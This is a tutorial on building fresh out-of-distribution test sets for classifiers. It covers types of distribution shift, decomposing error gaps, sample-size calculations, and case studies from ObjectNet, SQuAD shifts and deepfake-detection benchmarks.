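# Collecting fresh out-of-distribution test data to find classifier failures

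## What a fresh test set measures

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. It might identify the species in a photograph, mark an email as spam or not spam, or judge a news article real or fake. Developers train it on examples labelled with the correct class, adjusting the model until its answers agree with the labels. They keep some labelled examples, the original test set, out of training and score the finished classifier on them. The share it gets right is its accuracy, and the share it gets wrong is its error. A fresh test set is a set of labelled examples gathered later, independently of the training data.

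Wildlife cameras illustrate why fresh test data is worth collecting. Biologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the field and want a classifier to sort the pictures by species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained one on pictures from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the pictures that the same ten cameras took on other days, and 41% of the pictures from nine other cameras in the same region, which had a similar overall mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error on the new cameras was still more than double the error on the original ones.

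A fixed camera photographs the same bushes repeatedly, and a classifier can learn to label images by the bushes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the general problem: if most cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier can label cows successfully by detecting grass. Held-out cows from the same collection also stand on grass, so the shortcut fails only when the classifier is tested on cows elsewhere, such as on a beach. The camera result is old and the models behind it are obsolete, but *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on classifiers for UK wildlife, describes new locations as a persistent difficulty.

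Text classifiers can also score well on their original test data and fail on fresh data. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from one news agency and whose fake ones come from other outlets. Classifiers trained on it reach an F1 of about 0.99. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.) When Verma removed the agency's name, the topic tags and the duplicate articles, F1 fell only to 0.98, because the agency's house style remained. On an independently built collection of fact-checked claims, three classifiers trained on the corpus were barely better than chance at ranking fake claims above real ones. Those claims are much shorter than news articles, so some of the drop may come from the change of format.

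A classifier's stated confidence is not a reliable warning of errors. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text on out-of-distribution data, and only 69% of the detector's high-confidence answers were right.

### Kinds of distribution shift

In all these cases, the training data and test data come from different populations, a difference called a distribution shift. A population can be written as a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and their classes y, and shifts are usually named according to which part of it changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the main types.

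Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the rule that links an input to its class, stays the same. For example, a coyote in front of an unfamiliar hillside is still a coyote. Accuracy can still fall because the classifier learned only an approximation of the rule, and training tested that approximation only on the kinds of input in the training data.

Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of coyotes right and 60% of bobcats. Its accuracy is 84% where four in five animals are coyotes and 66% where four in five are bobcats, though its accuracy on each species hasn't changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is 75% in both places. In Verma's corpus, a simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 when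 it was trained on some topics and tested on others. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the training proportions of real and fake, F1 rose to 0.94. So roughly three quarters of the drop came from the changed proportions and a decision threshold that no longer suited them, and the rest came from the classifier being less able to tell the classes apart.

This kind of shift is also the easiest to repair. *Shift Happens* (2021), which uses the older name "prior probability shift", describes how to correct for it using Bayes' theorem. A developer who knows the new class proportions multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new proportion to its old one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

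With concept shift, the rule P(y | x) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example. An applicant who was a good risk last year could then be a bad one now, with the same income and debts. A collector who labels fresh examples by last year's rule will miss this change, however new the inputs are.

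Real shifts combine several changes. Images from a new camera have a new background and often a different balance of species, so Beery and colleagues checked the class proportions before attributing the extra errors to location.

### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

People use "out-of-distribution" for two problems that need different test sets. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a driving system trained in sunny weather. A car in the snow belongs to a class in the training data, so the system should still label it "car". If the system has no class for deer, any label it gives a deer will be wrong, so it should reject the input.

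A shifted set contains known classes under conditions the training data lacked, and the tester scores it by counting wrong labels. For an unknown-class set, which contains classes absent from the training data, the tester measures how well the system separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

A classifier can do well on the classes it knows and badly at detecting inputs from unknown ones. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among the classes it knows, with no share for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not push such a model to learn what would set an unknown class apart. A model trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features that distinguish trucks match something in the dog. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and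 trucks, a task that does not require the features that tell a dog from a cat. They then tried to detect dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those of the training images. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, most work on "out-of-distribution detection" is about new classes. Papers on "out-of-distribution generalization" are usually about new conditions. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues use "concept/semantic shift" for a fox shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, which conflicts with the credit-scoring use of "concept shift" above. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that the ambiguity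 may lead people to mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. Anyone reporting a result on a fresh set should therefore say which classes it contains and which conditions changed.

### Three gaps between the old error and the new

Suppose a classifier gets 10% wrong on its original test set and 18% wrong on a fresh one. There are three possible explanations, the most obvious being that the fresh examples are harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of a standard photograph collection and used a short piece of algebra to separate the three.

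Call the original test set S and the population it came from D. Call the fresh set S′ and its population D′. Write L for the classifier's error, so that L(S) is its error on the original examples and L(D) is the error it would have over the whole original population. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation always holds. All the interest is in what each bracket stands for.

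- **Adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D).** Developers try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the test set. Part of that winning score is luck with those particular examples, so L(S) comes out lower than the true error L(D).
- **Distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′).** This is the systematic difference between the two populations. It includes any condition the collector changed on purpose, and also whatever changed by accident: the source, the years the examples date from, the instructions to the labellers.
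- **Generalization gap, L(D′) − L(S′).** The fresh set is a finite sample, and its error differs from that of its population by chance.

Only the generalization gap has a known size. For a random sample of n examples and a true accuracy a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy and 2,000 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. At 10,000 examples, it is at most about one point, whatever the accuracy. Chance does not explain a rise in error rate from 10% to 18% in a set of either size.

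The gap between the old and fresh test errors doesn't show how much comes from tuning to the old test set and how much from a harder fresh population. Suppose a classifier has 10% error on the old set and 18% on the fresh one. Its true error on the original population might be 17%, with heavy tuning having lowered the measured error to 10%, in which case the fresh population is only one point harder. Or its true error might be 10%, in which case the fresh population is eight points harder. Collecting more fresh examples would reduce the chance error but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

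One way to tell whether tuning or the distribution gap caused a drop in accuracy is to score many classifiers on both test sets. If tuning caused it, later models, which have had more tuning, should gain less on the fresh set than on the old one. Recht and colleagues found that later models gained more on the fresh set, so they favour the distribution gap as the explanation for the drops they saw. They concede that tuning could still have contributed about the same amount to every model's drop, which this comparison would not detect.

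The other way is to split one collection at random, so that D and D′ are the same. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this routinely. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test set, the public part, while they work, and the other part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 examples in its public part. On this evidence, a drop of eight points on a fresh set is more likely to come from a difference in population than from tuning, at least when the original test set was reasonably large.

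Someone testing a new condition wants to measure the distribution gap, but that gap also includes incidental effects of how the data were collected. A tester interested in snow can collect two fresh sets by the same procedure, one with snow and one without, and compare the classifier's errors on them. Nobody has tuned the classifier on either set, so the adaptivity gap doesn't affect the comparison, and the incidental effects common to both sets largely cancel.

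### Measuring a rate and finding a failure

The algebra treats the generalization gap as pure chance, which is safe only if the classifier played no part in choosing the examples. For this reason, an earlier study by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), ran no classifier on the new images until they had all been collected. But a tester looking for a classifier's flaws has good reason to let it guide the search. A guided search suits finding out whether a given kind of failure exists, while collecting examples without the classifier suits estimating how often it fails in some population.

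Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) draw this distinction for software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. "Operational testing" runs a program on the inputs it will receive in use, which yields an estimate of its reliability. "Debug testing" probes wherever the tester expects bugs. It gives no defensible estimate of reliability, and it can waste effort because a method that is good at finding failures may find mostly trivial ones that rarely occur in use.

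A random sample can be used to estimate how often a classifier fails, but it is an inefficient way to find failures. If a classifier errs on 2% of inputs, a tester must label 500 random examples to find about ten errors. If a particular failure affects one input in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no cases of it. A directed search might find dozens of cases in an afternoon, but the tester could not tell from them whether the failure affects one input in a hundred or one in a million.

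Uneven sampling can partly reconcile finding errors with estimating accuracy. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) start from a large unlabelled pool of inputs from the field and sample more heavily where they expect errors, for instance where the classifier has low confidence. They then correct the accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling. For the same number of labels, their method exposed 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. But it needs a pool that represents the population and a known probability of selection for every example, and a keyword search of a public photo site provides neither.

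The right collection method depends on whether the tester wants to measure an error rate or find failures. To measure a rate, the tester defines a population, samples from it at random, and keeps every example with a clear label, regardless of the classifier's prediction. To find failures, the tester can keep only the candidates that a model gets wrong (adversarial filtering) or ask people to write or find inputs that the model misclassifies (adversarial collection). A single confirmed error shows that the classifier can fail in that way. A failure mode is a describable group of inputs on which the classifier errs more often than elsewhere. Establishing one therefore requires comparing error rates inside and outside the group, using examples that weren't chosen because the classifier got them wrong.

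### The order of the work

1. Choose the condition to test and decide how many examples the question needs.
2. Gather a candidate pool, mostly from public sources.
3. Label the candidates, and match their difficulty to the original test set where the comparison calls for it.
4. If the aim is to find failures, filter the pool with a model or ask people to fool one.
5. Sort the classifier's errors into groups and confirm any pattern on new examples.
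6. Check for contamination, such as test items that were also in the training data.
7. Interpret the score in light of how the examples got into the set.

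## Choosing the condition to test and the size of the set

Suppose a biologist worries that a wildlife-camera classifier may fail at night. "Night" could mean the hours after sunset, any dark picture, or the grey images that many wildlife cameras record with an infrared flash after dark. Writing down the definition before collection begins settles the question while nobody yet knows which choice would raise or lower the score.

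### From a worry to a specification

A specification has five parts, shown here with invented details.

| Part | Wildlife example |
| --- | --- |
| Population | Pictures of single animals from 40 cameras that supplied no training data, March to August 2026 |
| Condition | Taken between the end of evening twilight and the start of morning twilight, by the camera's clock |
| Classes | The 15 species in the training data; other animals go into a separate unknown-class set |
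| Error | The classifier's top answer differs from the species on which two biologists agree; pictures they cannot identify are left out and counted |
| Comparison set | Daytime pictures from the same cameras and months, with the same number of each species |

Choosing the comparison set usually takes the most thought. Different animals come out at night, so the two sets need matching species counts to keep label shift out of the comparison. The sets can still differ in other ways, such as how close the animals come to the camera.

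The definition of an error can change a score more than the condition being tested does. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports several scores for one model, LLaVA-OV, on the same 31,250 images from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The model scored 43% when it had to choose from a list of classes and was graded against the original labels, and 71% when it could answer freely and was graded against corrected labels. A tester who scored day pictures the first way and night pictures the second might wrongly conclude that darkness improves accuracy.

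Intuition is also a poor guide to which condition will lower accuracy most. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered test images in 133 ways and tested models that read both images and text on multiple-choice questions about them. On the more visual of the two question sets, heavy darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the images upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 strongest distortions did.

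A tester who suspects that several conditions cause failures can run a cheap trial of this kind on existing images before paying for new ones. The altered copies also make an ideal comparison because they differ from the originals only in the alteration. But a darkened daytime photograph has no infrared flash and no nocturnal animals, so a small drop in accuracy on such photographs doesn't show that the classifier will work well on real night pictures.

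### Four designs

The simplest design repeats the original collection process, using the same sources and instructions to gather new examples. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 this way. A repeat adds no new condition, so it cannot help answer the question about night. It measures how much the score changes when only the examples are new, which makes it a good comparison set for the other designs.

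Another option is to sample a new natural source where the condition already occurs. The examples are real, and a random sample reflects how common each kind is in the source, so testers can use it to estimate the classifier's error rate there. However, a new source differs from the old one in many ways, and the tester may not be able to tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

Testers can work out which factor caused the errors if they choose the factors to vary and assign their values at random, for instance by telling contributors where to put an object and how to turn it. Collecting data this way costs more, and the resulting mix of conditions is artificial. If chairs are upside down as often as they are upright, the overall error rate won't match the rate in real homes.

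The last design seeks hard cases, through adversarial filtering or adversarial collection. It gives no error rate, and its results may not carry over from one kind of difficulty to another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and a version of it hardened against deliberately altered images. The hardened version scored 34%, lower than the ordinary one, on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older classifier had got wrong.

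For a question like the one about night, the main thing to avoid is choosing test examples by intuition alone. A new natural source with a matched comparison set is usually the best starting point. Controlled variation is worth the extra work when the tester needs to know what caused the failures.

### One procedure, four sources of text

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) shows how to change the source of test data while limiting what else changes. It uses SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. The design also applies to classifiers, although this task isn't strictly classification. Answers are scored by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

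The researchers drew new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched their lengths to the original passages. They gave online workers the original instructions and interface, and paid them the original rate adjusted for inflation. One worker wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, and at least two others answered them. The researchers tested more than 100 existing models on the new questions. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

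| New test set | Questions | Articles, posts or reviews | Average model drop (F1 points) | Human drop (F1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 48 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 797 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 1,969 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 1,909 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

All drops are relative to the original SQuAD test set. The new Wikipedia set repeats the original collection, and the models lost only 1.5 points on it, so about 16 of the 17.4 points they lost on Amazon reviews come from the change of text. The human scores rule out badly written Amazon questions, or ones with no clear answer, as the cause, because people lost about as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Amazon reviews.

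Why performance drops on the reviews remains unclear. The researchers checked answer types, sentence structure and the kind of reasoning required, but none of these explained more than a small part of the drop.

The averages also hide large differences between models. A version of BERT, then a leading language model, lost about 2 points on the New York Times. XLNet, which had the best score on the original test, lost nearly 10. These models are long out of date, but a published average for a condition is still no substitute for testing one's own classifier.

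### ObjectNet, a controlled collection

ImageNet's photographs, which people chose to share online, tend to show objects in typical places and positions. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set without this bias, by paying workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph things in their own homes.

Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten, and the software offered uncommon objects more often to keep the classes even. The worker then received three instructions, each drawn at random:

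- a room: kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom
- a viewpoint: from above, from the side or at 45 degrees
- one of 50 rotations of the object.

Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the worker's phone showed an animated box turning into the required position. The box's faces were labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair, and it stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object. Workers saw no sample photographs, which might have steered them towards one style of chair.

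The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Two common faults were photographs of a screen (23%) and photographs from a site where many workers shared the same backgrounds (20%). The researchers estimated 1.5 minutes per photograph at $10 an hour, which comes to about $24,000 in wages, or 48 cents for each photograph they kept.

Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the 113 classes the two sets share. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right on ObjectNet, while people got about 95% in a preliminary test. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only to 50%, so unfamiliarity with the style of the photographs is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

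The researchers assigned each ObjectNet picture's room, viewpoint and rotation at random, which should make it easy to measure how much each factor matters, but their published breakdown is weaker than the data allow. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst, then averaged the ranked results across classes. This gave a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, and the same method gave 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. Ranking within each class inflates these gaps because each class has only about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. Even if the room made no difference, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by more than 10 points on average. It would be safer to compare all the kitchen pictures with all the bedroom pictures. The shared classes supply about 4,500 per room, enough to measure each room's accuracy to within 1.3 points, though pooling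 would miss effects that differ from class to class.

The drop of roughly 40 points seen in 2019 has since mostly disappeared. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images and classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes and 85.4% on ImageNet. *TuringViT* (2026) reports 81.1% on ObjectNet and 83.9% on ImageNet for its own larger model, and 84.4% and 83.1% for the competing SigLIP2-L. The paired scores aren't exactly comparable because ImageNet has more classes to choose from, but each pair differs by less than 3 points.

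These scores leave out 200 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. The restriction was unavoidable in 2019 because a classifier trained on ImageNet has no label for the other objects. Newer models can take any class name, yet the 113-class version remained the standard test. Bolya and colleagues object that it rewards performance on ImageNet's classes over generality. Their model's accuracy falls from 88.2% to 79.0% when it is tested on all 313 classes. Some of that fall must come from having more wrong answers available. Comparing models on the same classes controls for this, but the choice of classes still affects the result. Their model's lead over InternVL-C grows from 7.6 points on the 113 classes to 11.8 on the full set.

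ObjectNet can still reveal changes that don't show up on ImageNet. *TuringViT* added a final training stage that included video, which shows objects from changing angles. Its smaller model's ObjectNet score rose from 75.7% to 79.7%, while the model's ImageNet score barely changed, from 83.2% to 83.1%.

### How many examples

Rearranging the standard-error formula gives the number of examples, n, needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus h at an accuracy a:

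n = 1.96² a(1 − a)/h²

At 70% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points requires about 900 examples (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009). Halving the interval takes four times as many. Measuring how accuracy changes at night requires comparing two accuracies, and their difference is less certain than either one.

| Examples in each set | Interval for one accuracy near 70% | Interval for the difference between two sets |
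| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±12.7 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| 900 | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points |
| 3,600 | ±1.5 points | ±2.1 points |

It helps to decide in advance how large a drop would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 70% to 60%, the tester needs about 350 examples in each set. For a drop to 65%, the tester needs about 1,400 in each.

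Using the same images in both conditions can save a lot of labelling, because only the images whose result changes add to the uncertainty in the measured accuracy change. Suppose a tester darkens 869 images, as many as in the larger sample in Saxena and colleagues' study, and 30 correct answers become wrong while 15 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls by 1.7 percentage points, plus or minus 1.5. With two separate sets of 869 images and an accuracy near 90%, the margin would be 2.8 points, too wide to distinguish that drop from zero.

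All these formulas assume independent examples. Ten frames of the same coyote, taken seconds apart, carry little more information than one. If examples come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n examples carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The new Wikipedia set in the question-answering study has 7,938 questions, about 165 per article. Miller and colleagues treat the questions as independent and give an average interval of plus or minus 0.6 points. A correlation of 0.01 within articles would make the set equivalent to about 3,000 independent questions and widen the interval to about plus or minus 1 point. For the wildlife test, adding cameras is therefore usually better than taking more pictures from each one.

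### Many conditions and rare classes

A tester may want to divide the night pictures further, for example by rain, distance or season. Dividing a 900-picture set into nine equal slices leaves 100 pictures in each. The estimate for each slice then has an interval of plus or minus 9 points, which is too wide to detect most differences worth knowing about.

Small slices also produce false alarms. If 20 conditions each have 100 pictures and a true accuracy of 70%, the worst will typically score about 61% by luck. If the tester tests each one separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 133 conditions, about seven would look different from normal even if none were.

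One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 conditions, this raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to 3.02, so an interval of the same width requires 2.4 times as many examples. It often takes fewer examples to use the small slices to find the two or three worst conditions, then collect several hundred new examples for each.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare class to measure its accuracy precisely. If bobcats make up 2% of the pictures, a random sample of 900 contains about 18, and at 70% accuracy the interval for bobcats is roughly plus or minus 21 points. Getting 900 bobcats would mean labelling about 45,000 pictures. Balanced accuracy is also imprecise in such a sample because it gives every class equal weight, however few examples the class has. For two classes with 882 and 18 examples, both at 70% accuracy, its interval is plus or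 minus 11 points. With 450 examples of each, the interval is plus or minus 3 points. A tester who cares about each class should therefore set a quota for each one, and record the classes' natural proportions to estimate an overall rate later.

Quotas work only where enough examples exist. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports a class-by-class search of the photo site Flickr that found between 283 and 450,000 available images per class. Between about 25% and 100% of the images in each class were usable. A class at the bottom of both ranges would yield about 70 usable images, so its measured accuracy would have an interval of plus or minus 11 points.

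Leaving out rare classes can make a classifier look better than it is, because the common classes that remain are also likely to have the most training data. Barbu and colleagues left out 52 kinds of object as too rare, and Feuer and colleagues chose their 100 classes from those with more than 600 captioned images, which they acknowledge could bias their results. The specification should list any excluded classes. If the tester keeps a rare class, its result needs its own confidence interval, even when the classifier makes no mistakes, because 30 correct answers out of 30 are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

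## Finding candidates in public sources

Once the tester has a specification, they can start filling the candidate pool, which is everything gathered from the sources before labelling and selection. Photo sites, social networks and news sites hold far more material than a tester could afford to commission. But which examples end up in the test depends on what people choose to post, what they write beside it, and the search the tester must use to find it.

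### How the search shapes the pool

| Search by | Good for finding | Tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword | Named objects and species | Pictures whose owners used another word or wrote nothing |
| Tag or hashtag | Material that people want an audience to find | Everyday pictures, and anything posted to deceive |
| Upload date | Material newer than the classifier's training data | Older examples of the same condition |
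| Account or community | Many examples with a known maker | Variety, since one maker tends to reuse the same tools and places |
| Event or claim | Rare conditions such as floods, and fakes that nobody disclosed | Cases that no reporter or investigator wrote about |

Suppose a tester wants night pictures of coyotes. A search for "coyote at night" returns pictures whose uploaders thought the darkness worth mentioning, such as moonlit silhouettes, but few of the dull grey frames that wildlife cameras record. Searching for "coyote" alone and then checking the time recorded in each file often works better. This finds night pictures that nobody described as such, along with daytime pictures for comparison. However, the tester has more pictures to sort, and some sites remove the recorded time.

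Ranking adds another bias, because the first page of results usually favours popular or typical pictures. The tester can reduce this bias by collecting every result of a narrow query, such as one day's uploads, and sampling from those at random. Upload dates can also mislead, because a picture may be years older than its upload.

### Choosing by caption or by picture

ImageNet's creators found candidate images through web searches, then had people look at each one and decide whether to keep it. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would have looked like if its images had been chosen by caption alone. They used LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images from the web.

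For each ImageNet class, they kept the images whose captions contained one of the class's names, which left 21 million. Names alone are unreliable. For example, "puma" is another word for cougar, but on the web it usually refers to the sportswear brand. So they also used CLIP to compare each caption with the class's name and dictionary definition, and dropped the poor matches. They then removed images that fitted several classes, were tagged as unsafe for work, or contained the class's name as written text. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

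Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet, with every class counted equally. Weighting the classes by how common they are in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures also resemble one another significantly less than ImageNet's do.

Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that a caption carries much less information than a picture. People who choose images by looking at them can favour clear side views or plain backgrounds, even without meaning to. Choosing by caption prevents this because captions seldom mention such details. Shirali and Hardt avoided searching the captions for visual descriptions, which would have let such preferences back in.

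ImageNetV2 supports this account. Its three versions differ in average selection frequency, the share of annotators who say an image shows its proposed class. The version with the lowest average (73%) was about as varied as LAIONet, while the version with the highest (93%) was closer to the original ImageNet.

The pictures also had some influence on which images were selected, because LAION's creators had already used CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from wrong labels, since nobody checked all 822,000 images by eye. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2% between the two collections, which suggests that wrong labels are not the main cause, but this evidence is weaker because CLIP had helped to choose the images.

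Collectors should shortlist candidates by text, place or time, and look at the pictures only to label them. They should keep a dull or awkward picture if its label is clear.

### WildRF, a search by hashtag

Labels are harder to get for AI-generated media. People can agree that a picture shows a coyote but may not be able to tell whether it came from a camera or an image generator. Evidence for the label often has to come from outside the picture, and the choice of evidence largely determines which fakes the test set contains.

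In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit, X and Facebook by hand, relying on how people described their own posts. They found real images with hashtags such as #photography, #nature, #nofilter and #streetphotography, and fake ones with hashtags such as #deepfake, #AIart, #midjourney and #aigenerated. Their dataset, WildRF, has a training set of 2,400 images from Reddit and a test set of 1,250 real and 1,250 fake images from the three sites.

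One reason for collecting from social networks was that older collections stored real images as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and fake images as PNG files, which keep all of it. A detector could therefore score well by recognising compression. To test for this shortcut, Cavia and colleagues took 1,500 real and 1,500 fake images from an older collection and compressed only the fakes. Even mild compression cut their own detector's accuracy from 100% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

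Six detectors trained on an older collection averaged between 50.5% and 68.3% accuracy on WildRF. After retraining on the Reddit images, they averaged between 72.5% and 85.7%.

Some of that improvement may come from learning what people typically post under the hashtags. People who tag a picture #AIart often want to show off what a generator can do, so their pictures probably differ from street photographs in subject and style. This difference appears in both the training and test images. Cavia and colleagues accept that WildRF has biases but expect them to match those of the real world. That seems unlikely for the most harmful fakes, because someone who wants to deceive people has no reason to add #deepfake. A tester who has to use hashtags can at least match the subjects, for instance by collecting both generated and photographed street scenes.

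Some newer detectors do well on WildRF. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector called OmniAID had a balanced accuracy of 98.6% on WildRF but 62.5% on the paper's own collection, which was built from news events and fact-checks.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024, a pool of suspicious media

Another approach is to collect media that people already suspect has been manipulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used material from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site that checked media for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers began using the site in April 2024, and the public in September. Users uploaded files, pasted links or tagged the site's bot on X. The team also added X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated through Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections.

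The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. The team removed duplicates and any images or videos without a photorealistic face. Seven people labeled the rest by looking for original sources, published fact-checks and visible or audible signs of AI. They left out items they could not label.

Chandra and colleagues report their main results as AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of fakes a detector catches against the share of real items it wrongly flags, at each threshold for calling an item fake. AUC is also the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

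They tested three freely available detectors for each medium and compared the results with each detector's scores on its original test data. They report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a 50% fall from a perfect score of 1 leaves a detector at 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

| Medium | Average AUC on original test data | Average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fall calculated from these scores | Reported fall |
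| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 50% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 45% |

The published scores match the audio and image figures but show a smaller drop for video. With either video figure, the detectors performed close to chance on all three.

This pool is probably harder than everyday media, because people tend to submit what they cannot judge for themselves. It will contain few obvious fakes and few that were convincing enough to go unquestioned. The real items are also unusual, since something about each one made a person suspicious. About 61% of the submitted images are fake, but this does not measure how common fakes are online.

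The audio labels also depend partly on existing detectors. When no source settled whether a clip was real, the team called it fake only if it sounded artificial and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say it probably helps explain the strong results of commercial audio detectors, the best of which had an AUC of 0.93. A tester should avoid using any detector to label examples that will later test detectors.

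Newer systems do much better than the free detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their own company's product and report an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial detectors in the original study. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real videos, the product detected only 24% of the fake ones, so a fairly high AUC does not guarantee a useful detector.

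### WildAIGC-Bench, a search by event

Yu and colleagues, whose collection appeared in October 2026, started from public events and the claims people made about them. This can turn up fakes that nobody tagged, including small edits to genuine photographs. The process runs continuously:

1. Language models (GPT, Gemini and Qwen) run scheduled searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and related social posts for candidate images.
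2. GPT screens the candidates for relevance. For each one it keeps, it drafts a record of the image, the source page, the claim that the image accompanied and the evidence that AI was involved.
3. A human reviewer checks that the evidence concerns that particular image. It can be a creator's disclosure, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible mark left by a generator or a published investigation.
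4. Reviewers decide whether to admit the image. They reject duplicates, unusable files, obvious artwork and cases with weak evidence.
5. The team keeps the file as downloaded. If the picture sits inside a post or collage, they also save a crop of the picture alone.

The same process gathers real photographs of similar subjects, with photographers' credits, editorial records or archives as evidence.

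Checking the evidence for each individual image prevents the common mistake of assuming a picture is fake because fact-checkers found the story false. A false story can use a genuine photograph with the wrong date. A single web page may also show a fake beside the genuine original.

The collection has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 real photographs. Yu and colleagues used no AI-image detector to select them, so the set was not built around the weaknesses of any one detector. General-purpose models are a partial exception, because GPT, Gemini and Qwen models helped find the candidates and models from the same families were later among the systems tested. Human reviewers made the final decisions, but it is unclear whether this overlap raised or lowered those models' scores.

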